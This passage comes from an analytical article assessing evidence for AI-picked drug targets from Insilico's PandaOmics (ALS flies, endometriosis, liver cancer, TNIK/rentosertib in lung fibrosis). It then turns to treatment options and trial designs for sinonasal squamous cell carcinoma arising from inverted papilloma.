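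The test with the most targets used fruit flies. Pun and colleagues had proposed 28 targets for ALS, and they tested the 26 for which suitable flies were available. The flies modeled the most common inherited form of ALS, in which a six-letter stretch of DNA in the gene C9orf72 repeats too many times. They carried 30 copies of the repeat, which were active in their eyes and caused them to degenerate.

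For each target, the researchers suppressed the corresponding fly gene with RNA interference, which destroys a gene's RNA copies so that the cell makes less of the protein. They scored the eyes when the flies were 15 days old. Suppression reduced the degeneration strongly for nine targets and moderately for another nine, or 18 of the 26 (69%). It had a mild benefit for two targets and no effect for four. Suppressing FLT1 made the eyes slightly worse, and suppressing RPS6KB1 made them moderately worse.

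Pun and colleagues write that these results "confirmed the power of PandaOmics". But they report no tests of randomly chosen genes, so we don't know how many successes to expect without the software. The table uses three invented rates to show how much this matters.

| Share of comparison genes that would help | Expected successes in 26 tests | Chance of 18 or more successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | Practically zero |
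| 50% | 13 | 4% |
| 60% | 15.6 | 23% |

The 18 successes would be very strong evidence for the method if only 10% of comparison genes reduced the degeneration, but unremarkable if 60% did. A 60% rate would be surprising for genes picked at random from the whole genome, but less so for genes like the 26, because Pun and colleagues selected targets that already had published evidence linking them to ALS or to the death of nerve cells.

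Two comparison groups would therefore be useful. Testing randomly chosen druggable genes would show how easily a gene can pass the eye test. Testing genes that an ALS specialist picked from the literature without the software would show whether PandaOmics adds anything to what specialists know.

The researchers' scoring also favored some targets. Several human genes have more than one counterpart in flies, and the researchers used whichever had the strongest effect. DNMT3A counted as a moderate success even though suppressing its second counterpart had no effect. RARA counted as a strong success, although suppressing one of its four counterparts killed the flies. KCNB2 and KCNS3 share a single fly gene, so one experiment produced two of the 18 successes.

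Four of the 26 targets had already appeared in the same laboratory's earlier screens, and only one of the four, VCP, was a success. Without them, the hit rate would rise to 17 out of 22.

It is also odd that suppressing some of the genes helped the flies, because the data from patients might suggest that more of these proteins would help. P2RY14, RARA, SCYL1 and STUB1 were less active in patients than in healthy people in six of the seven comparisons for sporadic ALS, the form without a known inherited cause. Nerve cells grown from patients with familial ALS also contained less of the PPP3CB protein. Low activity may be the body's defence against the disease, or the genes may work differently in a fly's eye. Either way, a change in a gene's activity doesn't reliably show whether a drug should block the protein or boost it, in ALS or in tumours.

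NR3C1, one of the strongest successes in flies, has since been tested in patients, though not because of PandaOmics. It encodes the receptor for the stress hormone cortisol. Pun and colleagues pointed to a drug that blocks this receptor and had reduced signs of inflammation in mice with a similar disease. Its developer, Corcept Therapeutics, reported in December 2024 that the drug, now called dazucorilant, had not slowed ALS patients' loss of function in a phase 2 trial. The company later reported longer survival at the higher dose, so the target has not been ruled out.

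Pun, Leung and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive AI-driven analysis of large-scale omic datasets*, looked for genes that might be targets against both cancer and ageing. They proposed 23 genes whose effects on lifespan nobody had examined, but tested only one of them, KDM1A, in worms. The worms lived significantly longer when the researchers suppressed their counterpart of the gene, in three repeats with 90 worms per group. This is a respectable result for KDM1A, but it is no evidence about the other 22 genes. The cancer part of the claim rested on earlier work by others.

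### Nasopharyngeal cancer

The closest parallel to the sinonasal study is the search by Chung and colleagues for targets in nasopharyngeal carcinoma. They began with public data on 153 tumours and 41 healthy samples and ended with one gene, CACNA2D1. The ranking was only one of several steps that narrowed the list:

1. In all four data sets, 1,431 genes were consistently more active in the tumours and 1,040 were consistently less active.
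2. Of these 2,471 genes, 278 also changed in experiments with cancer cell lines, which are cancer cells that laboratories grow indefinitely.
3. PandaOmics scored and filtered the genes, and the researchers took the top 100.
4. They chose five candidates after examining the genes' activity in patients, cell lines and individual cells, and reading the literature on safety.
5. They selected CACNA2D1 after further laboratory work.

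If PandaOmics ranked only the 278 genes from the second step, as the study's workflow indicates, more than a third of them could get into the top 100. The earlier comparison with cell lines had cut the list almost ninefold, and the later choice of five candidates cut it twentyfold. CACNA2D1 ranked tenth. PTGS2, another of the five candidates, was chosen as a check on the method because researchers had already included it in three clinical trials for this cancer.

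Chung and colleagues singled out CACNA2D1 using evidence from outside the software. The Epstein–Barr virus infects many nasopharyngeal tumours, and its DNA can touch human chromosomes and switch on nearby genes. The researchers mapped these contacts. Of 14 druggable genes that the viral DNA touched and that were more active in tumours, ROBO1 and CACNA2D1 had the most contacts. The researchers rejected ROBO1 because normal cells also made large amounts of its protein. CACNA2D1, which encodes part of a calcium channel, looked better because three infected cancer cell lines made its protein, while a normal line didn't. In tissue from patients, tumours also had more of the protein than normal areas did.

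The team then tested whether the cancer depends on CACNA2D1 by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable the gene in a cell line called C666. The edited cells had about half the metabolic activity of unedited ones, a sign that fewer cells were alive or growing. Next, the researchers injected both kinds of cell under the skin of mice and measured the tumours for four weeks. Tumours from the edited cells stayed smaller. The reduction was a third according to the abstract, but according to the results section, the unedited tumours were at least twice as large after the first week.

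The abstract also misleadingly states that the tumours "shrank". The cells lacked the gene before they entered the mice, so the experiment shows that CACNA2D1 helps a tumour grow, not that blocking it would shrink a tumour a patient already has. The evidence comes from a single cell line, which the researchers chose because the gene was most active in it. The mice had weakened immune systems, and the main text doesn't give the number of animals. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study the cancer's spread, a major cause of death from the disease.

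In another experiment, the compound JQ1 reduced the growth of the cancer cells by about 85% and lowered the activity of CACNA2D1. This is weak evidence for the target because JQ1 blocks a protein that helps switch on many genes, any of which could explain the effect.

Gabapentin and pregabalin, which doctors prescribe for nerve pain, both act on the CACNA2D1 protein, so trying them against tumours would have been a more direct test. Chung and colleagues found 922 clinical trials of drugs linked to the gene, but none had examined whether the drugs slow tumours. The team reports no such experiment of its own, even in mice. Binding to part of a protein may do less than removing the whole protein, so the drugs might fail even if the target is good. Trying them in mice would still be the obvious next step towards repurposing them.

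Chung and colleagues disabled only one of their five candidates in cancer cells, so their study can't establish a hit rate. It shows that PandaOmics can contribute to a sensible target search when researchers have plenty of tissue data and a laboratory to test the results. Insilico's sinonasal announcement describes only the first part of such a search.

### Endometriosis and liver cancer

In the endometriosis study, Liu and colleagues tested three targets from a shortlist of 98 genes, and all three passed their tests. They used short pieces of RNA to suppress the two novel targets, GBP2 and HCK, in cells from endometriosis tissue. The cells multiplied more slowly, and about twice as many died. In mice with transplanted womb lining, a week of daily treatment with the same kind of RNA reduced the volume and weight of the growths.

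For the third target, ITGB2, the researchers used lifitegrast, an approved drug for dry eyes. They gave it to mice at three doses and in two ways, by injection under the skin and into the abdomen. The growths shrank relative to those of untreated mice, but the pattern was uneven:

| Dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Under the skin | Into the abdomen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Significant reduction | Significant reduction |
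| 0.50 | Significant reduction | No significant reduction |
| 0.75 | No significant reduction | Significant reduction |

If the drug works, a higher dose should usually work at least as well as a lower one, until side effects interfere. Each group had only four mice, so the gaps in the table may be due to chance, and some of the significant results could be too. The experiments with GBP2 and HCK had five mice per group.

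Liu and colleagues compared treated mice with mice given an inactive treatment, which is the right way to test each target. But as in the fly study, they didn't test other genes for comparison. They also hadn't yet checked whether suppressing GBP2 or HCK harms normal womb lining or fertility. Cells need many of their genes to multiply, so a treatment can slow the growth of diseased tissue without being specific to the disease.

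Insilico Medicine's *The Two-Front War Against Cancer and Aging* describes a search for liver cancer targets based on 1,047 tumour samples and 563 healthy ones. The researchers wanted targets that would help against both the cancer and cellular senescence, a state in which cells stop dividing but stay alive and can release harmful signals. They suppressed 23 candidate genes in the laboratory. In most cases, this slowed the growth of liver cancer cells, but only suppressing PRPF19 or MAPK9 also reduced the activity of senescence genes and spared normal cells.

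The experiment therefore succeeded for most of the 23 genes or for only two (9%), depending on how strictly one defines success. The stricter count is closer to what patients need, at least in requiring that a treatment spare normal cells. But it also requires an effect on senescence, which a cancer drug doesn't necessarily need, so 9% probably understates how well PandaOmics finds cancer targets.

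Even the two successful genes may not be good targets in every tissue. *PRPF19 regulates p53-dependent cellular senescence by modulating alternative splicing of MDM4 mRNA*, a paper by an independent group, had reported that suppressing PRPF19 in young human fibroblasts made them senescent, the opposite of what Insilico's researchers wanted. *PRPF19 modulates morphology and growth behavior in a cell culture model* describes PRPF19 as an essential gene whose effect on senescence depends on the type of cell. A drug that blocked PRPF19 throughout the body might therefore help the liver but harm other organs. The ALS and endometriosis studies used a safety filter designed to exclude essential genes like PRPF19.

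PRPF19 had also been linked to both liver cancer and senescence before PandaOmics identified it. *Prp19 Facilitated p21-Dependent Senescence of Hepatocellular Carcinoma Cells* had already reported the connection, so PandaOmics at least partly rediscovered it. The earlier paper makes it more likely that the gene matters, but makes the software's finding less impressive.

### TNIK and the drug rentosertib

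TNIK is the only PandaOmics target with a published trial of a drug that Insilico designed for it. It is a kinase, an enzyme that passes on signals in a cell by attaching phosphate groups to other proteins. The drug was tested in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Untreated patients live for a median of two to three years after diagnosis.

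PandaOmics played a large part in the choice of TNIK, but people set the terms of the search. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) ran the software on data from scarred lungs and kidneys. They restricted the search to kinases, which are encoded by only about 500 of the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and filtered for novelty and druggability. TNIK ranked first, and GAK, MST1R, PKMYT1 and STK26 completed the top five.

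Researchers already knew TNIK was involved in several signalling pathways that drive scarring. They had also made molecules that block it and published images of how two of them fit into the enzyme. But according to Ren and colleagues, nobody had studied TNIK as a target in IPF. The software's contribution was therefore to identify a plausible target that specialists had overlooked. The team took only TNIK forward, so we can't tell whether it was a better choice than the other four.

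Insilico then used a different program, Chemistry42, to design a molecule that blocks TNIK. Going from the search for a target to a compound ready for safety studies took about 18 months. The drug, now called rentosertib, reduced scarring in mice and rats, and 78 healthy volunteers took part in a phase 1 trial.

Rentosertib blocks TNIK more strongly than any other kinase that Ren and colleagues tested, but at somewhat higher concentrations it also acts on others, including the receptor for TGF-β, one of the main signals that cause scarring. A benefit in patients could therefore come partly from these other kinases. The best evidence for TNIK's own role comes from cultured lung cells, where suppressing the TNIK gene without the drug reversed some of the same changes that the drug did.

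The first trial in patients was a phase 2a study in China that mainly tested safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that 71 adults with IPF received either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. They continued to take their usual medicines.

Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, normally falls as IPF progresses. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Blood markers of scarring also fell. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* notes that the gain in forced vital capacity exceeded the smallest change that usually matters to patients, about 80 mL.

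But that threshold doesn't show whether the drug caused the change. The estimates are also imprecise, because each group had only about 18 patients. The trial report in *Nature Medicine* gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the gain on the highest once-daily dose, and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the change on placebo. Combining the two gives a difference of about 119 mL between the groups, with an interval of roughly −10 to 250 mL. The result is promising, but that interval is compatible with a large benefit or none.

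Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years, so the trial couldn't show whether patients keep the extra lung capacity or live longer. Some patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium. Liver problems are a particular concern because patients may need to take the drug for life.

Larger trials are much more informative. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a phase 3 trial of another IPF drug, admilparant, with about 1,255 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. The trial had almost 18 times as many patients as the rentosertib trial and lasted more than four times as long. Patients on the lower dose lost significantly less lung capacity than those on placebo, but the result for the higher dose wasn't statistically significant.

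IPF drugs can also fail after early success. A third drug, bexotegrast, slowed the loss of lung capacity in phase 2, but its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, stopped a later trial in 2025 after independent monitors became concerned about harm to patients.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose in its own phase 3 trial, GENESIS-IPF-3. It had announced the trial's start two months earlier, in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). If Insilico follows patients for a year, as the admilparant researchers did, results are unlikely before 2028.

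A clear success would be strong evidence that PandaOmics can find a target worth pursuing. It wouldn't show how often the software does so, and it would be only weak evidence that the software works for a rare cancer, for which it has far less data. A failure wouldn't prove the target wrong, because the drug could fail due to side effects or a poorly chosen dose.

### Hit rates and unpublished failures

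The published tests differ too much to yield one overall hit rate.

| Disease | Where researchers tested the targets | Targets tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | Flies | 26 | 18 strongly or moderately reduced eye degeneration |
| Cancer and ageing | Worms | 1 | 1 lengthened life |
| Nasopharyngeal cancer | One cell line, also in mice | 1 | 1 slowed tumour growth |
| Endometriosis | Cells and mice | 3 | 3 reduced growths |
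| Liver cancer | Cells | 23 | 2 met both criteria |
| Lung fibrosis | Cells, animals and patients | 1 | Promising phase 2a result, phase 3 under way |

Excluding lung fibrosis, where the decisive trial has only just begun, 25 of the 54 tests succeeded (46%). The rate would be at least 65% if every liver gene that slowed cancer cells counted as a success. Neither rate can be used to predict how many of the sinonasal targets would work, because almost half the tests were in flies' eyes and most of the rest were in liver cells.

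Published tests may also be a biased sample. Journals and researchers prefer positive results, and a company has little commercial reason to announce that targets picked by its software failed. If a company tested 20 targets and published papers only on the four that worked, readers would see only successes, although the hit rate was 20%. The three studies that tested only one target each are especially prone to this bias, because a team whose only target had failed might never have written a paper.

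There is no direct evidence that Insilico has hidden failures, and two of its studies give some reason to think it hasn't. Pun and colleagues reported results for every ALS target they tested, including the one that made the flies' eyes moderately worse. In the liver study, the company disclosed that 21 of 23 genes did not meet the combined standard. It still described the outcome as further validation of its strategy, which is generous because nobody had tested comparison genes.

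Insilico counts more than 50 academic publications by its staff in 2025, including 33 research papers, but a large number of papers doesn't solve the problem of selective reporting. Outsiders would need a list of all the targets that the company and its partners have tested, including the failures. Insilico doesn't appear to have published one or to have answered the criticism directly. Its papers instead cite the time-machine test as general evidence that the scores work, but that test only measures how well the scores predict which targets companies pursue.

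Company authorship creates a related conflict of interest. In the ALS study, 11 of the 20 authors worked for Insilico, as the paper discloses. Izumchenko, who worked on both the ALS and sinonasal studies, also co-wrote the ageing and TNIK papers. Researchers outside the company often ran the experiments, which is reassuring. For example, two researchers at the Mayo Clinic did the fly work, and the ageing study's worm experiments were done in Norway. But academics who publish with the company also have an interest in a positive result, and they may not be free to decide alone what to publish.

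A better test would cost much less than a clinical trial. Insilico could publish a dated list of targets before any experiments begin. An independent laboratory could then test them alongside random druggable genes and genes chosen by specialists, without knowing which were which, and report every result. Pun and colleagues took a step in this direction when they promised to release their ALS targets on a public website.

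## Existing treatments and how a proposed drug could be tested

Doctors usually treat SNSCC with surgery followed by radiotherapy, whether or not the cancer arose from a papilloma. A drug aimed at one of Insilico's targets would have to improve on the results of that treatment or help patients whose cancer has come back.

### Surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy

At the Beijing hospital where Wang and colleagues compared the two groups, 165 of the 234 patients had both surgery and radiotherapy. Another 60 had radiotherapy without surgery, and 9 had surgery alone. About a third of all patients also had chemotherapy.

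Treatment failed most often because the tumour grew back in the same place. This happened in 50% of patients with IP-SNSCC and 42% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The risk was highest in the first year. Among patients who had both treatments, surgeons removed the whole tumour less often in IP-SNSCC, even though the tumours were at similar stages. A drug that shrank the tumour before surgery, or killed the cells left behind, would address the main weakness of current treatment.

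These tumours are hard to remove because the sinuses lie next to the eyes and the brain. In advanced cases, surgeons may have to take out an eye or part of the base of the skull. They still try to operate first, partly because of a randomised trial of 119 people with head and neck cancer, described in *An Updated Review on Head and Neck Cancer Treatment with Radiation Therapy*. Among those with sinus tumours, 71% who had surgery and then radiotherapy had not died of the cancer after five years, compared with none of those who had chemotherapy and radiotherapy instead. The p-value was 0.05 despite this large difference, so the sinus group must have been very small.

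Chemotherapy before surgery might spare some patients the loss of an eye. *Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy and Surgery versus Surgery for Organ Preservation* (Saba, Flamand and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of EA3163, a randomised trial in patients who faced such an operation. Surgeons preserved the eye and skull base in 5 of 10 patients who had chemotherapy first and in 2 of 13 who went straight to surgery. ECOG-ACRIN (2024), the research group that ran the trial, called the results "striking", but a difference at least this large would occur about 17% of the time even if chemotherapy had no effect.

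The result was stronger (p = 0.049) among the 18 patients whose tumours were at stage T3 or T4a when pathologists examined them after surgery. However, chemotherapy can change the stage by shrinking the tumour, so the patients left in the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

### Immunotherapy

Pembrolizumab and nivolumab block PD-1, a protein that restrains immune cells. Doctors commonly use them for head and neck cancers that have returned or spread, but the large trials supporting this use usually excluded SNSCC. Lein, Fuereder and colleagues (2025) therefore collected the records of 18 SNSCC patients from hospitals in Vienna and Würzburg for *Monotherapy With Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*. The cancer disappeared in two patients, stayed stable in three and kept growing in 13.

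One of the two died of another cause 68 months after starting treatment, while still in remission. Remissions like this are valuable, but the response rate of 11% is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 1 to 35%). Two earlier groups of 11 patients each had response rates of 27% and 18%. Lein and colleagues don't report whether any of the 18 cancers had arisen from a papilloma.

Immunotherapy has a clearer rationale in tumours with faulty mismatch repair. Mismatch repair proteins correct errors cells make when copying their DNA. Without these proteins, mutations build up and produce abnormal proteins that make the cancer easier for immune cells to recognise. US regulators have approved immunotherapy for tumours with this fault, whichever organ they began in. In *Mismatch Repair Deficiency and Somatic Mutations in Human Sinonasal Tumors*, researchers found the fault in 4 of 125 SNSCCs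 (3.2%) and in one of ten sinonasal cancer cell lines, but they did not treat any patients.

At that rate, about 30 people a year in the United States would have an SNSCC with the fault. The fault is probably rare in IP-SNSCC too, since no sample in the Korean papilloma study had more than 2.66 protein-altering mutations per megabase, compared with 63 in the faulty cell line.

Newer trials combine immunotherapy with chemotherapy before surgery. The National Cancer Institute's *Testing the Addition of Cemiplimab (REGN2810) to Chemotherapy Treatment* describes a randomised phase 2 trial in advanced SNSCC. All patients receive carboplatin and paclitaxel, and half also receive cemiplimab, another PD-1 blocker. Patients whose tumours shrink enough then receive radiotherapy and chemotherapy without surgery, and the others have surgery. Clinical Trials Finder's *Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy With or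 Without Cemiplimab (REGN2810) in Sinonasal Squamous Cell Carcinoma* gives a target of 108 patients and a start date of 24 November 2026.

A smaller trial in Boston will give about 20 people with sinonasal cancer the PD-1 blocker toripalimab and chemotherapy before surgery, according to Find Trial's *Toripalimab plus carboplatin and docetaxel before surgery for sinonasal cancer*. It has no comparison group, so it can't show how much toripalimab adds to the chemotherapy.

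### Targeted drugs

EGFR is the most obvious drug target in IP-SNSCC because mutations in exon 20 of the gene are frequent in most patient groups. The laboratory evidence comes from three cell lines. *EGFR Exon 20 Insertion Mutations in Sinonasal Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, a review by Pacini, Cabal and colleagues (2022), describes them. Two lines came from IP-SNSCCs with exon 20 mutations, and the third came from an SNSCC that arose without a papilloma and had no EGFR mutation.

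Researchers treated all three cell lines with five EGFR inhibitors and measured the concentration needed to halve the cells' growth. Neratinib, an approved breast cancer drug, worked best, halving growth in the papilloma-related lines at concentrations as low as 143 nanomoles per litre. The older drugs gefitinib and erlotinib did so only at 913 or more. None of the five drugs worked in the third line, even at 10,000. This suggests that the papilloma-related cells depend on EGFR, but the comparison is weak because it includes only one line without the mutation.

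In lung cancer, gefitinib and erlotinib work well against the most common EGFR mutations, but exon 20 mutations narrow the pocket where these drugs bind. *EGFR Exon 20 Insertion in Metastatic Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer* reports that the cancer progressed in all six patients with exon 20 mutations who took EGFR inhibitors as their first treatment.

Companies then designed drugs for exon 20 mutations, with mixed results. Mobocertinib shrank tumours in 28% of 114 lung cancer patients, and US regulators gave it accelerated approval in 2021. Its maker withdrew it from the US market in 2023 after a phase 3 trial did not show a significant delay in progression, according to *Prevalence and Clinical Implications of Somatic and Germline EGFR Mutations*. *Uncommon and Rare EGFR Mutations in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Patients* describes a phase 3 trial of amivantamab, an antibody that binds both EGFR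 and another receptor, MET. Patients who received it with chemotherapy went a median of 11.4 months without progression, compared with 6.7 months on chemotherapy alone. Sunvozertinib, a pill that US regulators approved in July 2025, shrank tumours in 46% of patients in an international trial, according to *New Treatment Strategies for Rare Genomic Alterations*.

Amivantamab has also shown promise in head and neck cancer. Consultant360's *Amivantamab Shows Rapid, Durable Responses in HPV-Unrelated Recurrent or Metastatic HNSCC* (2026) reports that it shrank tumours in 47% of 102 patients who had already had immunotherapy and chemotherapy, with responses lasting a median of 7.2 months. This makes amivantamab a reasonable candidate for IP-SNSCC, but a trial in head and neck cancer generally can't show how well it works against exon 20 mutations in a sinus tumour.

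Zamuner and colleagues at Johns Hopkins tested a different pair of drugs, alpelisib and verteporfin, on a single cell line from the tumour of one woman with HPV-associated SNSCC. They grew the cells first as organoids, which are small three-dimensional clusters in a gel, and later as a flat layer. The tumour had a mutation in PIK3CA, which encodes part of the growth-signalling enzyme PI3K. Alpelisib blocks this enzyme, and verteporfin disrupts YAP and TAZ, two proteins that help switch on growth genes. Each drug reduced the number of colonies the cells formed, and low doses of the two together reduced it by more than their separate effects would predict.

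This is a useful lead for HPV-associated SNSCC, but the researchers excluded papilloma-related cancers from their study. Alpelisib could still be relevant to a minority of IP-SNSCCs. Pacini and colleagues cite 24 cases from the Michigan group, 4 of which had activating PIK3CA mutations. Those 4 tumours also had EGFR mutations, so blocking PI3K alone might not be enough.

### Why an approved drug is a shorter route

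If one of Insilico's targets already has an approved inhibitor, researchers could order the drug and test it on tumour cells within weeks. In many countries, a doctor could also legally prescribe it for a disease it isn't approved to treat. A new target would first need its own drug, as TNIK did.

The time saved depends on how doctors already use the drug. Alpelisib is a daily cancer pill, so its safety record is directly useful. Doctors give verteporfin in occasional infusions for an eye disease and activate the drug with a laser, so they know much less about the safety of giving it continuously to someone with cancer.

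A drug approved for one cancer may not work in another, even if both have the same mutation. Vemurafenib, which blocks a mutant form of the protein BRAF, shrinks tumours in about half of melanoma patients with the mutation. In bowel cancer with the same mutation, it shrinks tumours in only about 5% of patients, largely because bowel cancer cells respond to the drug by sending growth signals through EGFR instead.

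The case is weaker still if the only evidence is that a gene is more active in the tumour. If the tumour doesn't depend on the protein, an approved inhibitor could block it completely without helping the patient.

### The arithmetic of rarity

The estimate of about 150 new IP-SNSCC cases a year in the United States assumes that 15% of roughly 1,000 SNSCCs are linked to a papilloma. The share was 29% in the Beijing cohort, which would give about 300 cases, but a referral hospital may see an unusual mix of patients.

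The phase 3 trial of amivantamab in lung cancer had 308 patients, and *Targeted Therapies for EGFR Exon 20 Insertion Mutation in Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer* lists 354 for the phase 3 trial of mobocertinib. The table shows how long a US trial would take to enroll 308 IP-SNSCC patients.

| Share of new patients who join | With 150 cases a year | With 300 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 years | 1 year |
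| 10% | 21 years | 10 years |
| 5% | 41 years | 21 years |

Even these times are optimistic for a targeted drug. They would double if only half of the tumours had the target, and many trials also accept only patients whose cancer has returned or spread.

EA3163's researchers planned to enroll 82 patients but enrolled only 29 between March 2018 and August 2023, about five a year. ECOG-ACRIN's *EA3163 Clinical Trial Results Summary* (2025) attributes the shortfall to the rarity of the disease. At that pace, they would have needed 15 years to reach 82, and the new cemiplimab trial would need 20 years to reach 108. Both trials accept SNSCC with or without a papilloma, so a trial restricted to IP-SNSCC would probably enroll patients even more slowly.

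An ordinary randomised trial of a drug for IP-SNSCC is therefore unrealistic in one country. Researchers would have to recruit internationally, look for an effect large enough to detect in a few patients, or include patients with other cancers in the same trial. They would also need to rule out weak targets in the laboratory before enrolling any of the few available patients.

### Cells and organoids

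The cheapest test is to switch off the target gene in IP-SNSCC cells from several patients and see whether they stop growing. Researchers should do the same in cells from normal nasal lining. If an approved inhibitor exists, they should also test it, at concentrations it could reach in patients' tumours.

A target would look weak if the cancer cells kept growing without the protein, or if normal cells died just as readily without it. If the drug still kills cancer cells after researchers have removed its supposed target, it must be working through something else. The drug might still be useful, but its effect would no longer be evidence for the target.

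Some suitable cells already exist. Besides the two papilloma-related cancer lines, *An in vitro model and the underlying pathways of sinonasal inverted papilloma* describes a line from a papilloma with an exon 20 mutation, which grows inward in culture as the original growth does. The researchers also put EGFR mutations into cells from a nasal polyp. Two exon 20 mutations made the cells grow inward, but an exon 19 mutation did not. This is direct evidence that some EGFR mutations can cause the typical growth pattern. Drugs that block PI3K or another growth-signalling enzyme, MEK, made the mutant cells less invasive.

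Cells in a dish are a poor test of some of the changes that Insilico reports, because standard cultures and organoids of cancer cells contain no immune cells and few or no fibroblasts. A negative result would be strong evidence against a cell-cycle target, but much weaker evidence against a target in immune signalling or the extracellular matrix.

### Animal models

Researchers can next transplant pieces of patients' tumours into mice and let the tumours grow before giving the drug. This is closer to treating a patient than disabling the gene before the transplant, as Chung and colleagues did with CACNA2D1. The mice usually have weakened immune systems so that they don't reject human tissue, so a drug with an immune target would have to be tested in a different model, such as mouse tumours in mice with normal immunity.

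The strongest evidence against the target would be a tumour that kept growing at the same rate even though samples showed that the drug had blocked the protein. Without those samples, researchers couldn't rule out that the dose was too low. If the drug worked only at doses far above what people can tolerate, the target might still be valid, but the approved drug wouldn't be a practical way to act on it.

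Experiments in mice can also show how quickly a tumour becomes resistant. Pacini and colleagues describe mice whose tumours were driven by an EGFR exon 20 mutation and became resistant to poziotinib, another EGFR inhibitor, through additional mutations in KRAS or ERBB4. If every tumour shrank and then grew back within weeks, researchers would need to add a second drug before treating patients.

### Single patients and short trials before surgery

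For an approved drug, the first human evidence may be a case report, an account of one patient. A lasting remission would be a strong reason to continue if no other treatment could explain it. But successes are more likely than failures to be published, both in case reports and in tests of targets. A shared register of everyone who takes the drug would solve this problem by including the failures. Repeated failures in patients whose tumours clearly had the target would then be evidence against the drug.

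Researchers could also give a drug for two or three weeks before a planned operation and compare the pre-treatment biopsy with the tissue that surgeons remove. Each patient would serve as their own control, as in Insilico's matched samples. The review of radiotherapy cites a US database of 2,267 SNSCC patients with a median wait of 32 days between diagnosis and surgery, so a short course might fit within that time. The drug course must not delay surgery, because patients who waited longer for treatment had worse survival.

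A study like this might need only 10 or 20 patients. If the drug blocked a target in the cell cycle but just as many cancer cells were dividing afterwards, that would be strong evidence against the target. A fall in cell division would be encouraging, though it wouldn't show that patients live longer.

### Basket trials

A basket trial groups patients by a mutation or other tumour feature instead of by the organ where the cancer began. For example, IP-SNSCC patients with an EGFR exon 20 mutation could join a trial with lung cancer patients who also have one. The few sinonasal patients wouldn't need a trial of their own, and the shared trial would fill much faster than one limited to them.

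Even a small trial can rule out a large benefit. If a drug shrinks tumours in 20% of patients, the chance that none of 14 patients responds is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Researchers who see no response in 14 IP-SNSCC patients can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 20%. If every tumour had the target and 10% of the 150 new US patients joined each year, enrolling 14 would take about a year. If only one tumour in six had the target, the rate for PIK3CA mutations in the Michigan group, it would take almost six years.

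If a basket trial includes only four or five IP-SNSCC patients, researchers can use a statistical model that pulls their response rate towards the average of the whole basket, much as limma pulls a gene's variance towards the typical value. This gives a steadier estimate if the cancers respond alike. But if IP-SNSCC is an exception, as bowel cancer was for vemurafenib, the model can make an ineffective drug look promising for this cancer. Researchers should therefore also report the sinonasal patients' results separately. Taverna and colleagues warn that classifying sinonasal cancers by molecular features may similarly produce groups too small for anyone to verify that they matter.

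Basket trials also suit targets defined by a mutation better than those defined by gene activity. A laboratory can usually tell whether a tumour has a given mutation, but gene activity varies along a scale. If PandaOmics selected a target mainly because its RNA was more abundant in the cancer, researchers would first have to decide how much activity qualifies a patient for the trial and develop a reliable test to measure it.

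The cemiplimab trial could help with that groundwork. Its researchers plan to sequence DNA from biopsies taken before treatment and to measure RNA. If they enrol 108 patients, between 16 and 31 should have IP-SNSCC, based on the shares that Ferrari and colleagues and the Beijing hospital report. With the patients' consent, outside researchers could check how many of those tumours have Insilico's proposed targets, once the targets' names are available to them.
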